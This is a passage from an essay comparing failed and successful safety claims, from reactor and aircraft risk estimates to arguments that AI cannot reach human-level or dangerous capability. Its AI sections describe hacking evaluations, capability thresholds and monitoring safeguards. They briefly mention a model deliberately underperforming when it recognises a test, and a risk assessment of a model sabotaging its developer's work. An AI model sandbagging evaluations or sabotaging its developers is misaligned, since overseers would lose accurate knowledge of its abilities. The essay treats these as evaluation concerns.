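| Japan's guideline, 1990: plants need not plan for a long blackout | Probability | Failed, 2011 | Assumed independence: one earthquake and its tsunami disabled both power lines and generators |
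| Haruki Madarame, 2011: there will be no explosion | Design | Failed within hours | Scope: true inside the containment but not in the building around it |
| US licensing annex, 1971: accidents beyond the design basis are too improbable to discuss | Probability | Failed, 1979 | Omitted pathway: a small leak that the operators misread |
| Victor Stello, 1979: the hydrogen bubble cannot explode | Physical | Held | He named the reaction that removes the oxygen, and working reactors depended on it |
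| RBMK designers, early 1970s: the reactor shuts itself down if a large pipe breaks | Physical | Later calculations contradicted it | Premise: boiling sped up the chain reaction far more than the model allowed |
| Soviet experts, before 1986: the control rods will never be in a dangerous position | Probability | Failed, 1986 | Premise: the plant's own rules allowed that position |
| LA-602, 1946: a bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere | Physical | Held | It assumed the worst fusion rate, and later measurements were lower |
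| Castle Bravo planners, 1954: fallout will not reach inhabited atolls | Probability | Failed the same day | Premise taken from one earlier test; omitted pathway through the head of the cloud |
| AECL, 1985–86: the Therac-25 cannot overdose a patient | Design | Failed | Omitted pathway: software errors; then refusal of contrary evidence |
| Collider reviews, 1999–2008: no collision can destroy the Earth | Physical | Held so far | Separate arguments cover for one another |

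Some of these labels are debatable. AECL's analysts openly left programming errors out of their analysis, so the failure could also be that the company forgot the scope of its own argument. Several claims failed at more than one step. For example, the Japanese guideline was based on the assumption that a repaired power line would be enough, and it did not cover the switchboards, which the tsunami also flooded.

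### What the successful arguments have in common

All three arguments that held were physical claims about how nuclei, water or stars behave, which no operator can change by working badly or skipping maintenance. For example, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American nuclear plants, argues that it is impossible for a power plant to explode like a nuclear weapon, because only 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium in the fuel is the type that weapons need. The explosion of Chernobyl's reactor eleven years later was not like that of a nuclear weapon.

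Physical arguments can still be wrong. The RBMK designers used physics to calculate what would happen after a pipe break, and Lord Kelvin used it to calculate the age of the Earth, and both were wrong. Theorists found a way around the collider reviewers' original reason for dismissing black holes within two years, but the reviewers' conclusion held because there were other reasons to believe it.

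The failed arguments also differ from those that held in how their defenders handled objections. In nearly every failed case, somebody had described the problem in writing, or at least asked about it, before the worst harm occurred. TEPCO had calculated a 15-metre wave, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned about operators cutting off the cooling water, the Kurchatov Institute had described the effect of the control rods, and a hospital physicist had asked AECL whether its machine could produce an unspread beam. Nobody showed that these people were wrong. The arguments that held had critics too, but their defenders answered with a calculation or measurement that other experts could check. An outsider who cannot judge the physics can still find out whether anyone has answered the best objection.

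Three successes are not many to generalise from, and they may have been easy cases. Igniting the atmosphere was a much more far-fetched possibility than a valve sticking, so even a poor argument against it would probably have reached the right conclusion.

### Why accident inquiries cannot supply a failure rate

Seven of the ten claims in the table were wrong, but the failure rate for impossibility arguments in general may differ, because people remember these ten for what happened afterwards.

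Suppose engineers make 1,000 such claims and 10 of them fail. Each failure leads to an inquiry that makes the claim public. Of the other 990 claims, only three become well known, because the whole planet was at stake. A historian who collects the well-known cases will find 13, of which 10 failed, and will calculate a failure rate of 77 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent.

Nancy Leveson observed that a reassuring probability assessment had preceded every software accident she knew of, but this observation has the same limitation. If the makers of every dangerous machine commission such an assessment, every machine that has an accident will have one, however reliable the assessments are.

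Hindsight adds a further distortion. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave that outcome 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among people who did not know the result.

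Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found a similar effect in judgements about precautions. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a safeguard against flooding, and 24 per cent thought a flood likely enough to justify it. They asked others to judge the same decision after a flood, and 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent. Anyone who reads about TEPCO's 15-metre calculation today also judges it knowing the outcome.

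Hindsight can also make a prediction look better than it was. The Reactor Safety Study mentioned tidal waves as a possible cause of a nuclear accident, but judged the risk from them negligible. Although the passage can look like a forecast of Fukushima, the forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* points out that the study runs to 21 volumes and that someone looking back could pick out a passage like this.

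Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the claims, or of all the years in which the accident could have happened. Two industries come close to having such a count.

### Nuclear power: one in 20,000 and one in 3,700

The Reactor Safety Study took three years and cost about four million dollars. About 60 people worked on it under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They traced thousands of ways an accident could develop and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one in 200 per year across 100 reactors. They allowed for their accident probabilities being wrong by about a factor of five in either direction. They admitted they could not prove they had included every important accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much.

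The summary expressed more confidence than the work behind it. According to an NRC history, critics attacked the calculations until the agency appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis in 1977. The group praised the method, called some of the calculations "indefensible", and complained that the summary used "soothing tones" and ignored the uncertainty. The NRC accepted the criticism.

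Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared the study's figure with what had happened by the end of 2011. They counted four core melts in reactors built to generate power: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years, so the observed rate was

4 ÷ 14,766 ≈ 0.00027, or about one in 3,700 reactor-years

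This is more than five times the predicted rate. Four accidents are a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, but the prediction of one in 20,000 still lies outside it. If that prediction had been right for every reactor, we would have expected 0.74 core melts by then, and the chance of four or more would have been below 1 per cent.

Rasmussen's team studied American reactors cooled by ordinary water, though, and did not mean its prediction to cover every reactor. Those American reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016). At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 0.19, and the chance of at least one was about 17 per cent. One accident was therefore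 only slightly unlucky, and the American record is compatible with the study's figure, even though the world record seems to refute it.

The definition of an accident matters just as much. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* collects several accident counts made after Fukushima, and others have appeared since. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts every event that damaged a core, while *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts only what it calls major accidents.

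| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Reactor-years | One in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage in any reactor that ever supplied a grid, with three at Fukushima | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | Siu and colleagues |
| Any core damage, with Fukushima as one event | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1,900 | Visualizing Energy |
| The highest rating on the international accident scale, with three at Fukushima | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 | Siu and colleagues |
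| Core melt in a power reactor, with Fukushima as one event | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 | Rose and Sweeting |
| Core damage in an American water-cooled reactor | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 | Siu and colleagues |
| "Major" accidents | 2 | Over 20,000 | 10,000 | World Nuclear Association |

The highest rate in the table is nearly eight times the lowest. Counting only boiling water reactors with Fukushima's general types of containment would mean choosing the group because the accident happened there. It would give a higher rate of three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, or one in about 630.

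The trade body's count of major accidents has also changed. EnergyBC's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a May 2012 copy of the same page, lists three, including Three Mile Island. The current page lists only Chernobyl and Fukushima. Leaving out Three Mile Island is defensible if "major" means a large release of radioactivity. But a test of the Reactor Safety Study has to include it, because the study predicted core melts and about half the core at Three Mile Island melted.

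The same tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they count as one accident when estimating how often such causes arise. But most assessments give a frequency per reactor, and for comparison with those the count is three.

### Whether reactors have become safer

All these rates combine reactors from the 1950s and the 2010s. The Reactor Safety Study warned readers not to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors people then expected in the year 2000, because later plants should be better.

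Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so researchers have looked at smaller accidents, with mixed results. Rose and Sweeting used a list from The Guardian of 16 accidents at power plants, on which the rate settled early at about one per 1,000 reactor-years and showed no clear improvement afterwards. They also used a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, on which the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. Neither list is complete. The longer one includes 54 accidents at American reactors, when the rate elsewhere would have predicted about 15, and it is unclear whether Americans had more accidents or just reported more of them.

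Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled a larger list of 174 accidents and estimated the cost of each. The rate of accidents costing at least 20 million dollars began to fall in the 1970s, dropped markedly after Chernobyl, and then levelled off. They recommend estimating two or three such accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The median cost of an accident also fell after about 1980, from 283 million dollars to 77 million.

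But the rare, very expensive accidents became more prominent. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 accidents. Someone adding up the damage in 2010, after more than half a century of experience, would have missed more than half of today's total. A record like this looks good most of the time because the largest losses come from rare events that usually haven't happened yet.

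Forecasts from such data are uncertain for the same reason. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015), using similar methods, gave a range of 60 to 150 years.

### What the regulators say in reply

Siu and colleagues object to using world statistics at all. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, but they differ in design, location and regulation, and operators have changed many of them since the accidents. The NRC therefore prefers assessments of individual plants. Recent estimates from these assessments ranged from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 per year, with a median of about one in 20,000.

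This is a good reason not to use one in 3,700 as the risk of a particular plant, but a weaker reply to the charge that assessments are too optimistic. Every accident happens at a plant that differs from the others in some way, and engineers usually fix the fault afterwards. If that were enough to exclude an accident from the comparison, no accident could count against the method. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the assessments and the statistics should prompt analysts to re-examine how they build their models.

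Some specialists defend the assessments differently. According to Wheatley and colleagues, these specialists say that most assessments cover only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation, so it is unfair to compare them with a record that includes tsunamis. That is true, and Madarame defended his assurance the same way. The number is right within its scope, but people quote it without stating that scope.

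Analysts seem to predict failures of individual parts better than failures of whole plants. The assessments' failure rates for pumps and valves mostly agree with experience, and early guesses about how often disturbances would start were too high, erring on the side of safety. The bigger surprises came from what the models left out. The Reactor Safety Study gave only cursory treatment to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and analysts later had to develop detailed fire models. In 1990 a French study found that under some conditions core damage could be about as likely during shutdown as at full power. These are model errors in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's terms.

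The calculated risk of a reactor accident can depend heavily on the analyst. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 Japanese reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation and broad type, leaving out earthquakes, tsunamis and, where they could, internal flooding. The average calculated frequency of core damage was about one in 400,000 per year in Japan and one in 42,000 in the United States. Some of the Japanese figures were as low as those for much newer American designs. Equipment that Japanese plants added after Fukushima might explain a factor of two, but not ten. The researchers could not separate the causes exactly, but they attribute much of the gap to different data and modelling choices, and conclude that a low figure is not a direct measure of safety.

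Opinions of the Reactor Safety Study have changed over time. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, concluded from operating experience that the study's core-melt figure could not be too low, but engineers had not yet found out how much of the core had melted at Three Mile Island. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core-damage events, where a cautious official figure of one in 10,000 would predict one. It also concluded that assessments underestimate the frequency of billion-dollar accidents by a factor of about 100.

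An estimate that was too low by a factor of five, or possibly much less, is respectable for a first attempt. It is better than the judgement behind the 1971 annex, which included no figure that anyone could compare with experience.

### Aviation: one in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators use a standard much closer to calling an accident impossible. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any system failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely to be "extremely improbable". In 1988 guidance, the agency interpreted this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Such a failure should not be expected even once in the combined operating lives of all aircraft of that type.

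The number came from a rough calculation. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which roughly a tenth came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could have a probability of one in ten million. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and shared the allowance equally among them:

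0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk broke apart in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and any one of them could keep it flying. But lines from all three ran through the tail, and the broken engine disabled them all. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

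The crew had no procedure to follow because, the National Transportation Safety Board found, the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control too unlikely to need one. The argument failed at the same step as Japan's blackout guideline, because one event could disable all the backups. In 1985 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had already lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a pressure bulkhead burst, and 520 people died.

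United 232 is not strictly a failed one-in-a-billion claim, since the DC-10 entered service in 1971, before the FAA attached a number to its phrase. But the accident does show the weakness of such a number. As with the reactor vendors' figures for failed shutdowns, engineers can reach it by multiplying the failure rates of separate backups, a calculation that leaves out whether the pipes run close enough together for one accident to cut them all.

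John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can verify such figures by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take more than 340 years. Engineers therefore test parts for much shorter periods and calculate the rest. Their calculations depend on judgements about which tests are realistic and which failures are independent, and nobody can check those judgements to one part in a billion either.

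Yet flying is very safe. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack was one in 13.7 million per boarding in 2018 to 2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977. Downer accepts this record and explains it without relying on the calculations. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly many hours, and investigators study accidents and near misses in detail. Most of an airliner's design has therefore been tested in service for decades, and many people died before the industry learned some of the lessons.

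If he is right, a one-in-a-billion figure deserves more trust for a familiar part than for a new one, even when the calculations look the same. The standard may also help, because it requires engineers to look for single faults that could bring down an aircraft. Both explanations could be true, and the safety record is not enough to separate them because it also reflects better pilots, weather forecasts and air traffic control.

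Aviation might one day provide a real failure rate for this kind of argument. Regulators assume that each type of airliner comes with about 100 claims that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, so 30 types would supply about 3,000 claims. Someone would then have to check the accident records to find how many were wrong.

### Error rates in published research

Without such a count, Ord and colleagues looked for other evidence of how often expert arguments contain mistakes. One source is retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. Only about six in 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research had been retracted. But leading journals get more scrutiny than obscure ones, and according to a statistical model, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

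Ord and colleagues also cite a check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal that found flaws in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues suggest that one mistake in every 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts, who are probably better at arithmetic and have more time.

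These figures don't measure how often impossibility arguments fail. Most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, and many would not have changed the conclusion. The retraction rate understates error because it misses flawed papers that nobody has noticed, but it also includes papers retracted for misconduct. Only 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Safety reports could also be more or less reliable than medical papers, because some get more scrutiny and some get less. A collider report has a larger number of hostile readers than most papers, while a manufacturer's safety analysis may have none, as was apparently the case with AECL's for years.

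Given these figures, it is hard to believe that any long argument has less than a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, unless there is some special reason to think so. The figures don't show how likely a disaster is when the argument is flawed, but for reactors we can make a rough guess from the accident record.

New reactor designs come with calculated core-damage frequencies between about one in 25 million and one in 500,000 per reactor-year, according to Siu and colleagues. Take a design with a figure of one in ten million. Suppose that if the assessment is unsound, the reactor is no safer than the world's reactors have been so far, with one core melt in 3,700 reactor-years. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the assessment is unsound, the estimate becomes

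(0.0000001 × 0.99) + (0.00027 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0000028

or about one in 360,000. Other error rates give:

| Chance that the assessment is unsound | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 360,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 37,000 |

If the chance of error is 1 per cent or more, the designers' own figure hardly affects the result. But it is harsh to assume that a new reactor is no safer than the old ones if its assessment is unsound. It may have features, such as a large tank of water that drains into the core by gravity, that work even if the analysts missed something. If such features make it 100 times safer than the old reactors even when the assessment is wrong, a 10 per cent chance of error gives a risk of one in 2.8 million instead of one in 37,000. To achieve the same improvement through better analysis alone, the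 designers would have to cut the chance of error from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

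## Arguments that AI cannot acquire a dangerous capability

Analysts can check accident figures for reactors and aircraft against decades of operation. Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) cannot do have no such record, partly because the systems change every few months. Some of these claims are arguments from principle, in which a philosopher or scientist concludes that no machine could match human intelligence. Others are inability arguments, in which a developer concludes that a particular system is safe because it failed a test of some harmful skill.

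### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human, is mathematically impossible. They restated the argument and answered critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They argue that computers run algorithms and every algorithm implements a mathematical model, so a computer can reproduce what a system does only if someone can obtain an adequate model of that system. They say the human mind belongs to a complex system, whose parts depend on each other, whose behaviour depends on context, and which never settles into a stable set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can describe such systems only partly, so no program will ever do everything a mind does.

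In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compared a machine's version of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. They accept that the mind is physical, and their argument does not depend on how fast computers are.

The technical core of the argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many histories at a single moment. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, each round multiplies the money by

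½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which is a gain of 5 per cent. But a single player who keeps going will typically see it multiplied by

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. Someone who knew only the average over all players would badly misjudge what was going to happen to any one of them.

Machine learning has a related weakness. Training adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small. That error reliably predicts future performance only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met in human life, so a good test score does not guarantee good performance in new situations.

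They also answer two arguments that AGI must be possible. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. They reply that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain.

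Both replies seem sound, but they show only that AGI might be impossible. To show that it is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith have to get from "nothing guarantees good performance in new situations" to "it will never happen", and the statistics don't support that step. Human brains have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that brains respond well to unfamiliar situations without any preparation, but the ergodicity argument doesn't explain why a trained network couldn't sometimes do the same.

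Landgrebe and Smith are more careful about evidence from tests. They note that OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models had also memorised some of the solutions. They accept that bad tests weaken the case that machines are becoming generally intelligent but don't show that machines can't become so. They also make a testable prediction that models will fail on material absent from their training.

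### A proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no practical computer can keep up. The Dutch-language magazine Computable reported the paper as claiming that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning.

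The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has a large supply of examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. From these she must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves suitably a little more often than random choice would. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes the condition:

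Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here, s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of suitable behaviours and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin ε can be very small, and Ingenia's method need not succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easy on purpose, reasoning that if it is intractable, building a real human-like system must be at least as hard.

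They then connected her task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to determine which. If Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, she could run it on the labeled strings and check whether the resulting program beat chance. This would efficiently solve an intractable problem, so her method cannot exist.

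This reasoning has three main assumptions:

- **Hardness:** The labelling problem really is intractable. Nobody has proved this outright, but it follows from conjectures that most computer scientists believe.
- **Success:** Human-like behaviour requires at least a small advantage over chance. That is a generous definition and hard to object to.
- **Data:** The examples can follow any pattern that a computer could generate efficiently.

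Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption about data. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the examples as human behaviour, but their proof requires the learning method to work on any data. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess. A method might learn well from data like this and fail on the artificial strings in the labelling problem, in which case there is no contradiction.

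Guerzhoy applies the argument to another task to show that it must contain an error. The mathematics uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs. Computers have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a computer cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

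A defender could answer that people can carry out almost any procedure, so records of human behaviour must include some unlearnable patterns, such as a cipher's output. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and that if they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps might also be in the data and make learning easier. Predicting a cipher's output without its secret key is impossible, but failing to do so hardly counts as lacking human intelligence.

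This objection seems decisive against the proof, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible. LA-602 also replaced an intractable question with a simpler one, but with each simplification chosen to overstate the danger. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to do the equivalent by making Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but their assumption about data made it harder, so their result is not a lower bound on the real task's difficulty.

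Even a repaired proof would describe how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. It therefore could not show that any particular system is infeasible, and no single working system could refute it.

### Whether danger requires a human-like mind

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will match people at open-ended conversation or at adapting to whatever happens. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no one can produce human-like behaviour in general by training on examples of it. Even if both are right, a machine could still be very good at something dangerous. Van Rooij and colleagues call present AI systems "decoys" at best, but a system that can break into a hospital's computers does as much damage whether or not it has a real mind.

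Existing systems are uneven in this way. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses "jagged" to mean that a model often matches human experts but does much worse than people on some parts of many tasks.

The arguments from principle would matter more for other dangers. An AI system that tried to run a country against the will of its people would have to deal with millions of people reacting in unexpected ways. If Landgrebe and Smith's argument were sound, it would be a reason to expect the system to fail. An AI system would have to deal with far fewer such reactions to steal data or help someone make a toxin.

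### What a failed test can establish

An inability argument needs no theory of the mind. Testers give a model a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and the model fails. They conclude that nobody could use it to cause that harm. The conclusion depends on several premises:

1. Causing the harm requires the skill that the test measures.
2. The test drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model would also fail if someone tried many more times than the testers did.
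4. Nobody will later make the model more capable with extra training, better tools or more computing power.

The premise that a model lacks a dangerous skill can be false even when the model fails a test, because it may have failed for a reason that has little to do with that skill. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model did not finish because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that led to the equipment. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show a lack of skill with industrial systems.

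Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes work. A model may do much better if testers let it reason step by step or keep the best of several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its safety tests had left out these basic techniques, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. More computing can also improve results. In the institute's April tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested.

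AECL's engineers ran into the same problem when they typed too slowly to reproduce the Therac-25's fault.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails all ten attempts in a test is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Someone who then used the model 50 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

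1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

or more than 99 per cent. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence of inability, even if the test was otherwise perfect.

Improvements made after a model is tested are hard to allow for. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a margin between a tested model's ability and the dangerous level. In 2024 the company said that it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, and that it had relied on rough predictions.

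### Developers who could no longer rule it out

Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic must apply the stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. To avoid applying them, the company therefore has to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. AECL did the opposite when hospitals suspected the Therac-25, treating the machine as safe until someone could make it fail.

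Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below its weapons threshold. In May 2025 it could no longer say this of a new model, Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better on weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. The company had not concluded that the model was dangerous, and it might remove the safeguards after more tests. It also noted that testing takes longer as a model gets closer to a threshold. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore hardest to check when the model is close to having it, which is also when people most need to know whether the claim is true.

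With the new safeguards, Anthropic was in effect now arguing that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help with a weapon but that the safeguards would stop people from getting that help. Other AI programs monitored users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. More than 100 security controls made the model harder to steal. This design claim could prove false if the safeguards fail.

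OpenAI took similar steps on biology in June 2025 and on hacking in 2026. Its highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

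A company might want its product to seem powerful, so an announcement like this is not strong evidence on its own. But OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, and the AI Security Institute's tests supported that rating.

OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra include training the model to refuse. In the company's tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so much depends on the other safeguards.

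Both companies still make some inability arguments. When Anthropic tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4, it also ruled out needing the next level of protection. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, another of its thresholds. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published an assessment of the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

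### Eight months of hacking tests

The AI Security Institute's hacking tests show how quickly evidence that AI cannot do something can go out of date. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 it reported that a model had, for the first time, completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. The institute estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

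| Reported | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a much better protected network | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt; GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

A second model, GPT-5.5, also beat The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skills increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently. If so, a developer could give a model dangerous hacking skills without intending to.

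The institute spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

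The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the Institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders might have stopped the attack. But disabling the safeguards is the right way to test a claim that AI lacks a capability, because safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do.

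In April the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It did not claim that AI would be unable to, so the tests are not an example of a failed impossibility argument. But anyone who had based such an argument on the models' limits in April would have been wrong by December. Forecasts also underestimated progress. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projections.

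Zero Energy also bears on Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar material. The two Astra models found routes that nobody had planted, and the institute saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer network is a logical system, unlike a mind or a society. That would save their theory, but it would also mean that the theory never ruled out AI learning to hack.

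Safeguards on the leading models do not rule out the danger either. The Decoder reported that in an earlier round of the institute's tests, the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. People can run a downloaded model without its developer's monitoring.

### Limits that tests still find

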